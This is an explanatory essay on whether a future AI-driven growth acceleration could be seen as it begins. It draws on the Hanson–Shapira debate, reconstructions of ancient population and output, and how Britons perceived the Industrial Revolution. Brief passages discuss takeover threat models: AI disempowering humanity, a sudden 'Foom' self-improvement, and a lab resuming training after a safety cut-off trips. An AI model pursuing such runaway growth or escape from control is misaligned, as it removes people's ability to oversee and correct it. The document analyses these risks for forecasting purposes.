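# Would a new acceleration in growth be noticed as it begins? The evidence from past transitions

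## The claim that past accelerations could be seen early

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. Output grows much faster now than it did before the Industrial Revolution, roughly two hundred years ago, and farming societies probably grew faster than the hunter-gatherers before them. One of the debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* suggests on these grounds that acceleration may be something of a historical norm. Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause another acceleration, in which machines would take over most of the work that people do today and output would grow many times faster than it does now.

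What to do now depends a good deal on whether anyone would notice such a change as it began. If accelerations can be seen early, governments and companies can watch for the signs and save most of their effort until the signs appear. If not, they have to prepare beforehand, while they still know little about what they are preparing for.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a 2024 debate that people can see accelerations as they happen. His opponent was Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and argues that advanced AI will probably disempower humanity. Shapira published excerpts with commentary as *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. He asked whether Hanson's way of extrapolating from history would let people notice a huge disruption in time. Hanson answered that the last million years show fairly steady change with occasional accelerations,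 and that even with the accelerations, "in the moment, you can see things accelerating". He expected that in future, too, "we will be able to track the acceleration as it happens". In that exchange he named nobody who had watched a past acceleration in this way.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. An economy with a constant growth rate grows exponentially, so its output takes as long to rise from 100 to 200 as from 200 to 400. This period is the doubling time. For a growth rate *g*, written as a fraction, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). When growth is slow, this is about 70 divided by the rate in percent.

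Take an economy that has long grown at 2% a year, moves to 4%, and some time later moves to 8%.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years, from a start of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 122 |
| 4% a year | 18 years | 148 |
| 8% a year | 9 years | 216 |

The moves from 2% to 4% and from 4% to 8% are accelerations. Steady growth at 2% is not, because the rate doesn't change, but it can look like one because the economy adds more each year. An economy of 100 adds 2 in a year, and an economy of 200 adds 4.

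An acceleration also has to last, or it is only a boom or a recovery from a slump. Nobody can tell in the first year whether a rise in growth will last. One year after the move from 2% to 4%, the economy is about 2% larger than it would otherwise have been, a gap that an ordinary upswing could produce. After five years the gap is about 10%. People therefore usually identify the onset, the date from which the growth rate is rising, in hindsight. The detection delay is the time from the onset until an observer could conclude, using only the data available at the time, that growth had sped up.

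Hanson has a far larger change in mind than the one in the table. He estimates that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, or grows a little under 5% a year. According to Shapira, Hanson's main scenario is that the doubling time falls to two months, an extrapolation from his model of history as a series of long "growth modes". An economy that doubled every two months would be 64 times as large after a year. Nobody could overlook that once it was under way, so the dispute is about how the acceleration would look early on.

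### The case for waiting

Five years before the debate, Hanson had set out what follows if problems come with warning. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, interviewed him about the risk from advanced AI in general, not about growth statistics. Hanson started from the view that people should leave most problems until they appear in substantial form, because people will then know more and have more resources to spend. He asked the interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction, which they could have done very little about.

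His example of an ordinary problem was car crashes, which are small, local and frequent, so engineers can study real ones. He accepted that people sometimes work on failures that never occur, as nuclear plant designers do when they go through everything that could break, but they have a concrete design to work from. He also accepted some exceptions, such as a treaty to stop two rivals from building a weapon that both would regret. He was "mostly skeptical" that AI would bring many big problems that people have to coordinate on before they see "actual concrete signatures of the problems".

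Much of this depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. In his example, human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it arrives in a single jump that could come at any time, the chance is about 1 in 200 every year, and he agreed that half a percent for next year would be high enough to justify doing something now. If it arrives through many small steps, the date might shift by 10% in either direction, and there is almost no chance of it arriving next year.

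The single jump is close to "Foom", a scenario Hanson had debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. In that scenario, AI improves enormously in one place, so fast that nobody can influence the result once it has begun. Hanson told AI Impacts that the argument for early work is perfectly plausible if one grants Foom. He thought its probability was above zero but that Yudkowsky and others overestimated it.

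His evidence for small steps came from the record of innovation. The most-cited papers in a field account for a fairly small share of its citations, and that share hardly varies between fields. The best available locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, seemed to him a large step, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

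This is decent evidence about the size of individual innovations, but weaker evidence that people would have warning, because a process can advance in thousands of small steps and still be over within a year. Hanson's argument requires steps that are small and also come slowly enough for people to respond between them, and citation counts don't show how fast the steps come.

In a short note on the interview, Bergal (2019) identified another reason for Hanson's position. Hanson then thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and Bergal suspected that this explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. He therefore had two reasons to wait, because he thought AI was distant and that there would be warning before it arrived. Anyone who now thinks AI is much closer than Hanson did in 2019 can justify waiting only by the expected warning.

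While waiting, Hanson wanted perhaps a dozen to a hundred people to keep thinking about the problem and asking whether its time had come. He also suggested that it might be time to set up a tracking system, possibly using O*NET, a database in which people had rated some 800 categories of US jobs for how automated they were, on a scale from one to five. Hanson reported that about 25 mundane variables predicted half of the variation in automation between jobs, and that the pattern had changed little in twenty years. A break in the pattern could be a sign that the time had come. He added that such a series would track the actual effects of AI, not the extreme possibilities.

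Hanson also held back because he worried about false alarms. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that the time for space colonization is now, and the public has learned to discount them. He feared that repeated early warnings about AI could likewise leave people unwilling to listen when a warning was correct. This concern is fair, and it applies to any monitoring system. A watcher who reacts to every small rise in growth will catch a true acceleration sooner but will also raise more false alarms.

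### Three questions inside one claim

The claim that past accelerations could be seen early might mean that the data available at the time contained a signal, that someone living then recognized it, or that there was still time to act. Each meaning needs its own evidence.

Whether the data contained a signal of faster growth depends on what was measured. When Shapira pressed him, Hanson conceded that people would see new growth "if you were in the right place tracking the right things". He gave the example of the early human population, which a million years ago had started to double faster than before, though still only once in a quarter of a million years. Someone who counted all mammals together might have missed the change.

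Accelerations are hard to see early in a total because they tend to begin in a small part of whatever people are measuring. A commenter on *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a 2023 online discussion of Hanson's views, roughly guessed that farming in Mesopotamia began among 100,000 to a million people, and the Industrial Revolution in Britain among a few million. If 1% of an economy began to grow at 30% a year while the other 99% continued at 2%, the whole would grow by 2.3% in the first year, which no one would remark on. Growth would be 2.9% after five years, 4.9% after ten and 9.8% after fifteen. Someone who followed only the small sector would see the change almost at once.

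Fast growth in a small sector or single country is common, and often isn't evidence that world growth is accelerating. The debater in Asterisk points to double-digit growth in China, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong as they caught up with richer economies. Hanson told Shapira that small parts of the world have accelerated briefly and then declined, whereas the longest runs of exponential growth belong to the world as a whole. Local figures can therefore show an acceleration earlier than world figures, but they also raise many more false alarms.

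Whether anyone at the time recognized the signal is a question for historians. Most of the series that economists now use for early periods were reconstructed long afterwards, so a bend that is plain in a modern chart may not have appeared in any figures available in 1780. Even where the numbers existed, somebody had to collect them, compare them over decades and conclude that the growth rate had changed permanently. Hanson's phrase about what "you can see" in the moment could refer to a real observer of the period or to an imagined modern one sent back with the right tables.

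The time left to act depends on three dates: the onset, the detection, and the point of no return, after which a response comes too late. Warning time is the stretch between detection and the point of no return. In other words:

warning time = (point of no return − onset) − detection delay

Even this is an upper limit, because it counts from the moment when the data would have supported the conclusion. If people draw the conclusion later, they have less time to respond. In the four invented cases below, the data contain a clear signal ten years after onset.

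| Case | Signal clear | Someone reads it | Point of no return | Warning time | Time left for a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change, prompt reader | Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 40 | 30 years | 28 years |
| Slow change, late reader | Year 10 | Year 45 | Year 40 | 30 years | None |
| Fast change, prompt reader | Year 10 | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Very fast change, prompt reader | Year 10 | Year 10 | Year 8 | None | None |

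If a response takes five years to organise, only someone who reads the data promptly during the slow change could respond in time. Yet in all four cases, an economic historian with the full series could truthfully say that the acceleration was visible in the data.

Shapira makes the same point with tigers. A tiger species that could read economic statistics in the late 1700s would have had a few decades to respond to the Industrial Revolution, but tigers adapt through genetic selection, which takes hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks people who wait for data on jobs are in a similar position. The analogy is unfair in one respect, which Hanson had touched on in the debate. People have institutions for monitoring events and coordinating a response, while other species had very little ability to do either. Hanson's estimates of the length of the next transition, about five years in the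 debate and roughly a decade in the text that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, are therefore encouraging only if those institutions can respond in less time than that.

People may also see a warning and carry on, leaving the danger in place. A commenter on that post gives a hypothetical example of an AI company with an automatic cut-off, which halts the training of a new model when some measure of danger passes a threshold. The cut-off halts training as intended, but the staff test the half-trained model and find nothing obviously wrong. Management can then resume training or pause to study the problem while competitors catch up. The commenter treats resuming as fatal and doubts that the company's lead would last long enough to study the problem.

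Hanson's critics doubt that growth figures would give useful warning. Shapira thinks the data on a runaway AI might accumulate over a year, a month or even a day, and Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree about whether output would speed up beforehand. A great change may also take a long time to affect output. In *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, the historian argues that new technologies already amount to an evolutionary change in what it means to be human, but that this change "has not yet spilled over" into growth.

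## Choosing which past accelerations to count

Most lists of past accelerations have two entries, the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution, which people remember because the growth lasted. These lists leave out the times when growth rose and then fell back, which an observer would have had to distinguish from a lasting acceleration. Anyone who uses such a list also assumes that growth sped up at particular dates, but the evidence for that depends on figures that are mostly guesswork before about 1800 and on the kind of curve economists fit to them.

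### Where the early figures come from

Nobody at the time measured world product, the total output of the world economy. Researchers reconstruct it by multiplying estimates of population and output per person. According to David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), researchers arrived at the population figures by copying or adjusting one another's numbers and extending them backwards, using ancient censuses and studies of how many people a given kind of farming could feed. The published totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right because they are based on one another.

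Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas has the most figures for the centuries before the Common Era. The economist Michael Kremer used it for 10,000 BCE to 1900 in an influential 1993 paper, and Roodman uses it too. For earlier dates, both rely on three numbers Edward Deevey proposed in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Ben Garfinkel reviewed the early datasets as a hobby project in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

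Output per person is even harder to estimate. Angus Maddison gave world figures for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and at shorter intervals after that. Roodman uses these figures and assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and earlier. Brad De Long used a different method in 1998. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher, and he used that relation to estimate incomes from population growth back to 1 million BCE. Roodman doubts that a relation from a time when incomes were rising above subsistence also holds for the much longer period when they stayed near it. The two methods differ even on whether income per person rose or fell between the years 1 and 1000. Maddison's estimate falls from $467 to $453, while De Long's rises from $404 to $494.

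Roodman takes his error ranges for population from a database built for climate modelling. They are 1% either way for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Errors of this size distort growth rates more than totals. If population rose from 200 million in the year 1 to 450 million in 1500, it grew by 0.054% a year. If the true figure for the year 1 was 300 million, the rate is half that, and growth in the preceding millennia was faster. A moderate error in one estimate can therefore add an acceleration to the record or remove one.

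The data are also sparse. Roodman's preferred series has 36 observations covering twelve thousand years, and Hanson's has 54 covering two million years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes this history in a way that produces a definite list of accelerations. It treats the world economy as several economies combined, each growing at its own constant rate. Hanson calls each of these economies a growth mode. Each faster-growing economy starts out tiny and eventually overtakes the slower one before it.

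The simplest way to combine the modes is to add them up. Hanson preferred a more flexible formula. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new, the total is

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

With *a* = 1 this is plain addition. A larger *a* makes the switch more sudden, as when the new way of living replaces the old, and an *a* near zero makes it gradual, as when the two help each other. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two ways of living that competed for the same land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. The fitted values in the May 2000 revision are as follows.

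| Version | Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Became the largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE |
| | Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BCE |
| | Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 |
| Four terms added | Hunting | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE |
| | Farming | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BCE |
| | No name | 58 years | 1.2% | 1730 |
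| | Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 1903 |

Hanson could not find a natural interpretation for the mode that doubles every 58 years. It seems to be there only because plain addition makes the change from farming to industry too quick, and leaving it out makes the fit visibly much worse. The two versions have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. One author using one dataset can therefore date the arrival of the modern economy to 1730, 1903 or 2020.

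The abstract of Hanson's December 2000 revision describes the same three modes, with farming substituting for hunting and industry complementing farming. According to the abstract, each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before it and multiplied world product by a few hundred. The May values are consistent with both claims. Farming doubles about 250 times as fast as hunting, industry doubles about 140 times as fast as farming, and each mode accounts for roughly eight to nine doublings of output.

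Even this model gives no clear starting date for industrial growth. In the preferred version, the growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new rates, and the weight shifts along an S-shaped curve. The fitted values imply that growth had reached twice the farming rate by the 1530s, 1% a year by about 1790 and 2% by about 1870. The new mode's weight takes some 430 years to rise from a tenth to nine tenths, compared with about 2,400 years for farming. Hanson describes the farming transition as sharp and the industrial one as smooth. That is right in doublings of the new economy, of which the farming transition took fewer than three and the industrial one nearly seventy, but not in years. An observer would experience the change in years, and would want to know which growth rate to treat as the sign that a new acceleration had begun.

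Some of the fitted values are unreliable. The preferred version of Hanson's model puts world economic growth at about 5.5% a year at the crossover in 2020, when the old and new growth modes carry equal weight. In Roodman's figures, the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the crossover moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the model is less reliable about timing than about growth rates, which limits its use for dating an onset.

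The hunting figure depends on two early estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The first comes from genetic evidence, which counts only the ancestors of people alive now, not everyone living then. The second comes from a 1984 calculation by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the area and population density that Weiss stated and got 9.65 million people, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss quickly assumed that the paper contained a mistake. The evidence does not support the three-digit precision of "224,000 years".

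### Growth that has no beginning

Kremer explains the same history without separate modes. He observes that ideas can be shared without being used up, so a better plough helps everyone who copies it. If each person is about equally likely to have a useful idea, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Before industry, better technology mostly fed more people and left each of them about as poor as before, a situation economists call Malthusian. More people then had more ideas, so population grew at a faster rate as it got larger.

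Roodman writes the general form of this as

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is the size of the economy or the population and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and the rate never changes. If *B* is above zero, the rate keeps rising as the economy gets larger. This is hyperbolic growth. With *B* = 1, an economy that took 1,000 years to double takes 500 years for the next doubling and 250 for the one after, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. The rule is the same throughout, so no date separates the slow part from the fast part. Asking when the acceleration began is then like asking when a falling stone began to speed up on its way down.

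Nothing real grows to infinity, and the projected dates have varied. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected infinite population for Friday, 13 November 2026. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Roodman, takes this to have been tongue in cheek. A hyperbola that Hanson fitted to his own series reaches infinity in 2004. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date at 2052, give or take ten years.

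Kremer tested his version on population growth up to 1960, just before birth rates began to fall worldwide, and in one specification estimated *B* at 1.22. Roodman's objection to the statistics is that Kremer attaches a random error to each observation but doesn't let the error feed into later growth. A plague that kills a third of the population also removes the ideas those people would have had, and so slows growth for a long time afterwards. Roodman therefore models world product *Y* as a process that random shocks push around at every instant:

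d*Y* = (*sY*^(1+*B*) + δ*Y*) d*t* + σ√(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

The first term is output reinvested in whatever makes the economy productive. The second is depreciation, with δ negative. The last is the shock, and σ sets its typical size. Roodman picks the parameters that make each observation most probable given the one before. This allows for alternative histories, such as one in which someone invents the wheel a thousand years earlier.

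In the version Roodman mildly prefers, which starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one figure per decade after 1950, *B* is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Most of the observed history lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The median simulation that starts from 2019 reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, rather than as a literal prediction.

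The model fits the data less well than it appears to from the percentiles. Output moves steadily towards the upper end of the model's predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and steadily towards the lower end from 1960 on. The same pattern appears more strongly when Roodman predicts each figure from earlier data alone. The model thus underpredicts growth in the industrial century and overpredicts it in the last sixty years. On the model's smooth curve, the growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of *B* and the years remaining. With 28 years remaining in 2019, this implies growth of about 6.5% a year, well above the 3.7% average of the previous two decades.

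Adding Deevey's three older figures creates another problem. Starting from a million years ago, the fitted model then gives a 97.8% chance that growth never takes off. Roodman thinks that either humanity was very lucky or the model is badly incomplete, and he accepts that it surely is incomplete. Errors in the ancient numbers matter less than one might expect, since shifting all of them down or up by their full error range moves *B* only to 0.49 or 0.62.

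The table below compares the growth rates implied by the rival curves' fitted values. The last column uses Roodman's *B* and a curve that ends in 2047, and leaves out shocks and depreciation.

| Year | Hanson, preferred | Hanson, four terms | Hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 0.0003% | 0.001% | 0.015% |
| 1000 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| 1500 | 0.13% | 0.16% | 0.33% |
| 1700 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
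| 1800 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 2000 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.9% |

The curves are practically the same in 1700. They differ by a factor of about two in 1900, where the data are fairly good and fit Hanson's curve best, and after 2000, where all the curves are too high. They differ most in 10,000 BCE, by a factor of fifty, but the population estimate for that date could be off by 100%.

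### Whether the early data can decide

Garfinkel tested the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. Growth certainly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend rather than being a one-off change. When he estimated *B* from the population figures up to 1700, he got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. Zero, which means no acceleration, is well within that range. He also put little weight on the estimate because the population figures are so bad.

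In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano conceded the main point about the data. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by 13,000. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, that rate gives a hundredfold increase over the previous ten thousand years. This is far more plausible, and it would remove most of the evidence for an acceleration before 1500.

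Christiano didn't think this helped the case for separate revolutions. He argued that once the bad data are removed, the evidence is only that growth sped up over the very long run and again after 1500, and continuous acceleration fits both. Three exponentials have more parameters to adjust, so they ought to fit better even if they are wrong. He also thought people take sharp revolutions seriously mainly because of the same sort of historical folklore that Garfinkel rejects when it comes as population figures. The point about parameters applies to Hanson's comparison too. Hanson reports an average error of 10% for the best hyperbola and less than 2% for his modes, but the hyperbola has fewer parameters and no allowance for shocks.

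Garfinkel answered that he started from the differences between the societies themselves. Foragers on the move can't accumulate much capital. Farming economies ran on muscle and wood, and most of their people were poor, uneducated and largely unfree. He finds it easy to believe that such economies had different limits on how fast they could grow. He also doubted that the figures after 1500 could settle the question, since a one-off change spread over several centuries would look much like a continuous one. Potatoes and maize from the Americas probably also raised population a lot in those centuries, which may have been a fluke. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something caused them all to change together. The logic seems right, though Garfinkel can point to the common view among historians that many of them did change within a few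 centuries.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals one, but any *B* above zero gives growth that keeps accelerating. Roodman's own estimate is about 0.5. He also complained that few people in this debate specify how large and how random the errors may be, so "fits well" has no exact meaning. Yet he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. When his model is fitted only to data up to 1700, it gives a probability of about 0.1 to output at least as high as that of 1820. The 1820 level is therefore only mildly surprising, which shows that total output had departed little from the older trend even decades after the usual date for the start of the Industrial Revolution.

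The early data don't settle which of the two pictures is right. *A note on historical economic growth* leans towards continuous acceleration but calls the record only a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit". AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's series, from which Hanson built most of his own, and finds growth rates rising roughly in line with the size of the economy.

If growth comes in modes, an observer can compare current growth with the old rate and can in principle be early or late in noticing a departure from it. If growth is hyperbolic, acceleration is the normal state, so a detection delay has no starting point. Under either view, one can still ask when growth passed a level that matters, such as 1% a year, and how long it took anyone to notice. For that reason, the dates for each case below are ranges.

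### Whether farmers multiplied faster than foragers

Everyone lists the beginning of farming as an acceleration, although nobody measured it. *From Foraging to Farming* (Weisdorf 2003) dates the earliest shift to about 10,000 years ago, some three thousand years before farming becomes the larger part of the world economy in Hanson's model. Two kinds of evidence on how much population growth changed seem to conflict.

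One kind of evidence concerns births and settlement size. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel reported in 2002 that fertility rose sharply after the shift to farming. Within a few centuries, typical communities grew from about 30 people to 300 or more. This looks like a quick acceleration. A tenfold rise over five centuries is about 0.5% a year, six times the farming rate in Hanson's fit. But a village can also grow because people move in from elsewhere.

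The other kind uses radiocarbon dates. More people leave more charcoal and bone, so the number of dated samples from each century is a rough index of population. The regional series that Garfinkel gathered often show isolated bursts of growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. Roodman took them to suggest that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. But Christiano read them as showing that growth over the whole period could have averaged about one doubling in 2,000 years. That is about 0.035% a year, less than half the rate in Hanson's fit.

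Both can be true. Villages may have had more births and, before long, more deaths, so that growth surged after the adoption of farming but was slow on average. The papers behind the radiocarbon series usually attribute the bursts to intensive agriculture, but Christiano noticed that they often seem to use the burst itself to define when agriculture became "intensive", and Garfinkel admitted that he couldn't rule this out. Christiano also distrusts radiocarbon counts when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind, as foragers do when they settle down. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the counts are useless for choosing between the two pictures of growth.

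Growth must still have sped up at some point, because if foragers had always doubled every 2,000 years, their number would have multiplied by about a million billion over 100,000 years. The timing is less certain. Garfinkel guesses that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the variation in population before farming, so part of the speed-up may be older than farming and have another cause. Averaged over millennia, growth was also far too slow for anyone to see. At 0.035% a year, a band of 100 people gains one member in about 29 years.

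### Growth that ended

Growth also rose in many places and then stopped. Garfinkel calls the boom before England's switch to fossil fuels an "efflorescence", and the word suits any rise in population and output that lasts for some generations and then levels off.

Song China is the best-known example of an acceleration that did not last. Its population roughly doubled in the eleventh century, while farmers planted faster-ripening rice, ironworks expanded and the state issued paper money. The growth ended with the invasions and upheavals of the following centuries. In the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic, trade, shipping and peat fuel supported what was probably the richest population in Europe. The population of the Netherlands roughly doubled between 1500 and 1650, then barely rose for a century.

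Neither Song China nor the Dutch Republic permanently raised world growth, so they aren't accelerations in the sense that matters for the forecast. They belong on the list because people living through them would have seen much the same early signs as in a true acceleration. Britain's industrialisation began in a similar way, according to Garfinkel's summary of the historian Robert Allen's account. Expanding trade produced a boom in English textiles and unusually high wages. The boom did not rest on invention and could have ended as others had. High wages and cheap coal then made it worth developing labour-saving machines, and new technology came to drive growth. On this account, the Industrial Revolution began as an efflorescence that did not end, and no one could have told it from the others early on by growth figures alone.

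Some candidate accelerations are far easier to date than others. The productivity changes since 1950 form a separate group because official statistics recorded them as they happened. For the spells of faster growth that ended, the growth rates below are for population, because there is no agreed series for output.

| Case | Onset range | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Data quality | Did it last? |
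|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | About 8000 to 4900 BCE, possibly earlier | 0.0003% in Hanson's fit | 0.08% in Hanson's fit; about 0.035% if population doubled every 2,000 years | Very poor: population uncertain by 100%, radiocarbon counts in dispute | Yes, if farming did raise growth |
| Song China | Tenth or eleventh century | Unknown | About 0.7% | Poor: counts of registered households | No |
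| Dutch Republic | Sixteenth century | Unknown | About 0.5% | Fair for its time, but one small country | No |
| Industrial growth, whole world | 1530s to 1903, depending on model and threshold | About 0.1% to 0.3% in 1500 | 3.7% in 2000–2019 | Poor before 1800, with population uncertain by 25% in 1700; fair by 1900 | Yes, so far |

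## What people saw during the Industrial Revolution

Historians usually place the start of Britain's Industrial Revolution between 1760 and 1780. The period is a good test of whether people can recognise an acceleration while living through it, because Britons had newspapers, a customs service that recorded their trade, and outstanding economists. The leading economists of the period, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, all expected growth to end.

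### Why the economists expected growth to stop

All three thought of production as a combination of land, labour and capital. Labour and capital could increase almost without limit, but the supply of land was limited, and nearly everything people made depended on it. Wool, leather, timber and the charcoal that ironworkers used to smelt ore all came from the land. To produce more, a country had to farm worse land or put more work into the land it already farmed. Either way, each extra worker added less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns.

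Ricardo argued that landowners would gain as population grew. Suppose a worker on the best land grows 100 bushels of wheat a year. As population rises, farmers have to use land on which a worker grows 80 bushels, and later land on which a worker grows only 60. Farmers compete for the best land, so its owner can charge a rent of 20 bushels per worker, and later 40. That leaves 80 bushels per worker for wages and profits on every farm, and later 60. Douglass North (1981) summarises the theory in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* as a prediction that rising rents would absorb any increase in productivity. In fact, rent's share of national income fell by half in the decades after Ricardo wrote.

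Malthus's *Essay on Population* (1798) argued that unchecked population grows by multiplication (1, 2, 4, 8), while food supply grows at best by addition (1, 2, 3, 4). If wages rose, people would have larger families until wages fell again. Ricardo accepted this, and wrote in 1817 that "the laws of nature" would keep the rewards to labour and capital permanently low.

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith suggested a way to tell how close a country was to its limit. He reasoned that interest rates fall as a country runs out of profitable investments. The English government could borrow at 3% in peacetime and the Dutch government at 2%, while rates in Scotland and France were higher than in England. Smith concluded that Holland was close to having its "full complement of riches" and that England was some way behind.

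Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, thinks Adam Smith was right to see England as following the Dutch. About 40% of English working men farmed in 1800, much the same share as in the Dutch labour force of the 1670s. Towns of 5,000 people or more held 27.5% of the English population, compared with 24.7% of the Dutch population in 1600 and 33.9% in 1700. Dutch growth later stalled, as Smith's theory predicted, so the best comparison available suggested that England would level off too.

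In Wrigley's view, coal made the difference. It is the remains of plants that grew some 300 million years ago, so people could burn it for more heat without giving up fields to woodland. Steam engines then turned the heat into motion, which had previously come mostly from human and animal muscle. In an article for VoxEU, a site on which economists summarise research, Wrigley estimates that coal supplied half of all the energy used in England and Wales in the 1700s, about 80% in the 1800s and over 90% in the 1850s. He argues that the best-informed people of the time had considered lasting growth and "firmly dismissed" it, even though the way around their objection was already in use.

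The same estimates make the economists' mistake more understandable. Coal use per head roughly doubled every fifty years for three centuries, so even an observer with Wrigley's modern figures would have found no sharp change in its growth rate in the late eighteenth century. For Wrigley, the Industrial Revolution was distinctive more because growth did not slow down than because it sped up. Nobody can tell that a slowdown has failed to happen until after it was due.

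North adds that little of what Smith could see was new in kind. Population, cities and incomes had all grown before he was born. Large factories already existed, and steam engines had pumped water out of coal mines for decades before James Watt improved them. North also says the number of farm workers was still rising, while Wrigley thinks it hardly changed between 1600 and 1800, so on either account farming did not look like an industry in decline.

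### How far other people noticed

Economists are a small group, and their theory may have blinded them to what others could see. *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution* (Riello and O'Brien, 2004), a London School of Economics working paper, summarises what other historians found in the writings of Britons of the period. It then examines about ninety accounts by foreign travellers, most of whom visited Britain between 1815 and 1851.

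According to one summary, most of the population and most of the governing class seemed unaware for several decades that they were living through a transition to a modern world. Many famous writers, including Jane Austen and Lord Byron, seemed unaware of it too. Even in the thirty or forty years after the wars with France ended in 1815, few educated Britons thought their economy was going through a change that mattered for the history of civilisation.

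Geography explains much of this. The new industries clustered in the North, the Midlands and the Scottish Lowlands, and large parts of the country looked much as before. The ruling families lived on their estates and spent part of the year in London and Bath. Politicians knew something of industry but paid more attention to overseas trade. Before the first census in 1801, a significant minority of educated people believed the population was stagnant or falling, though its growth was speeding up.

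Joel Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, calls the claim that people at the time were unaware of the Industrial Revolution "simply and patently false". He thinks it comes from reading too few authors, such as Adam Smith, who published early, Thomas Malthus, who cared mainly about population and farming, and Jane Austen, who lived mostly in southern England. The people he cites as aware of the change include Patrick Colquhoun, a Scottish merchant and statistician, who wrote in 1814 that no one could consider the past thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment". They also include Robert Owen, who ran cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland and in 1815 credited the new machinery with a rapid increase in the country's wealth, industry and population.

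Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, likewise argue that many people at the time had "little doubt" about the size and importance of industrial change. Their two witnesses are again Colquhoun, whose remark they date to 1806, and Owen. Riello and O'Brien name the same two men, but as exceptions. The testimony of these two men shows that an attentive person could see the change, but it is weak evidence of how many people did.

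The historians also disagree about individuals. Riello and O'Brien put William Wordsworth among the unaware, while Mokyr finds unambiguous references to the Industrial Revolution in his work. Riello and O'Brien also list Ricardo, although he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles* in which he worried about machinery's effect on employment. Ricardo could have known all about machines and still expected growth to stop. According to Mokyr, Wrigley argues that all three economists understood the technology of their day and ruled out lasting growth mainly on theoretical grounds.

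Foreigners had an advantage because they could compare Britain with home. Technicians and industrial spies had visited since the early eighteenth century, usually to study particular machines, and factory owners tried to keep them out. A gun factory in Birmingham turned away even the King of Saxony. As the wars with France ended, ordinary travellers began to visit mills and forges as well as castles and lakes. A visitor named Escher thought the factory chimneys looked like Egyptian obelisks. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French political writer, described thirty or forty factories on the hills around Manchester. Flora Tristan, a French socialist, wrote that a 500-horsepower steam engine filled the soul with terror.

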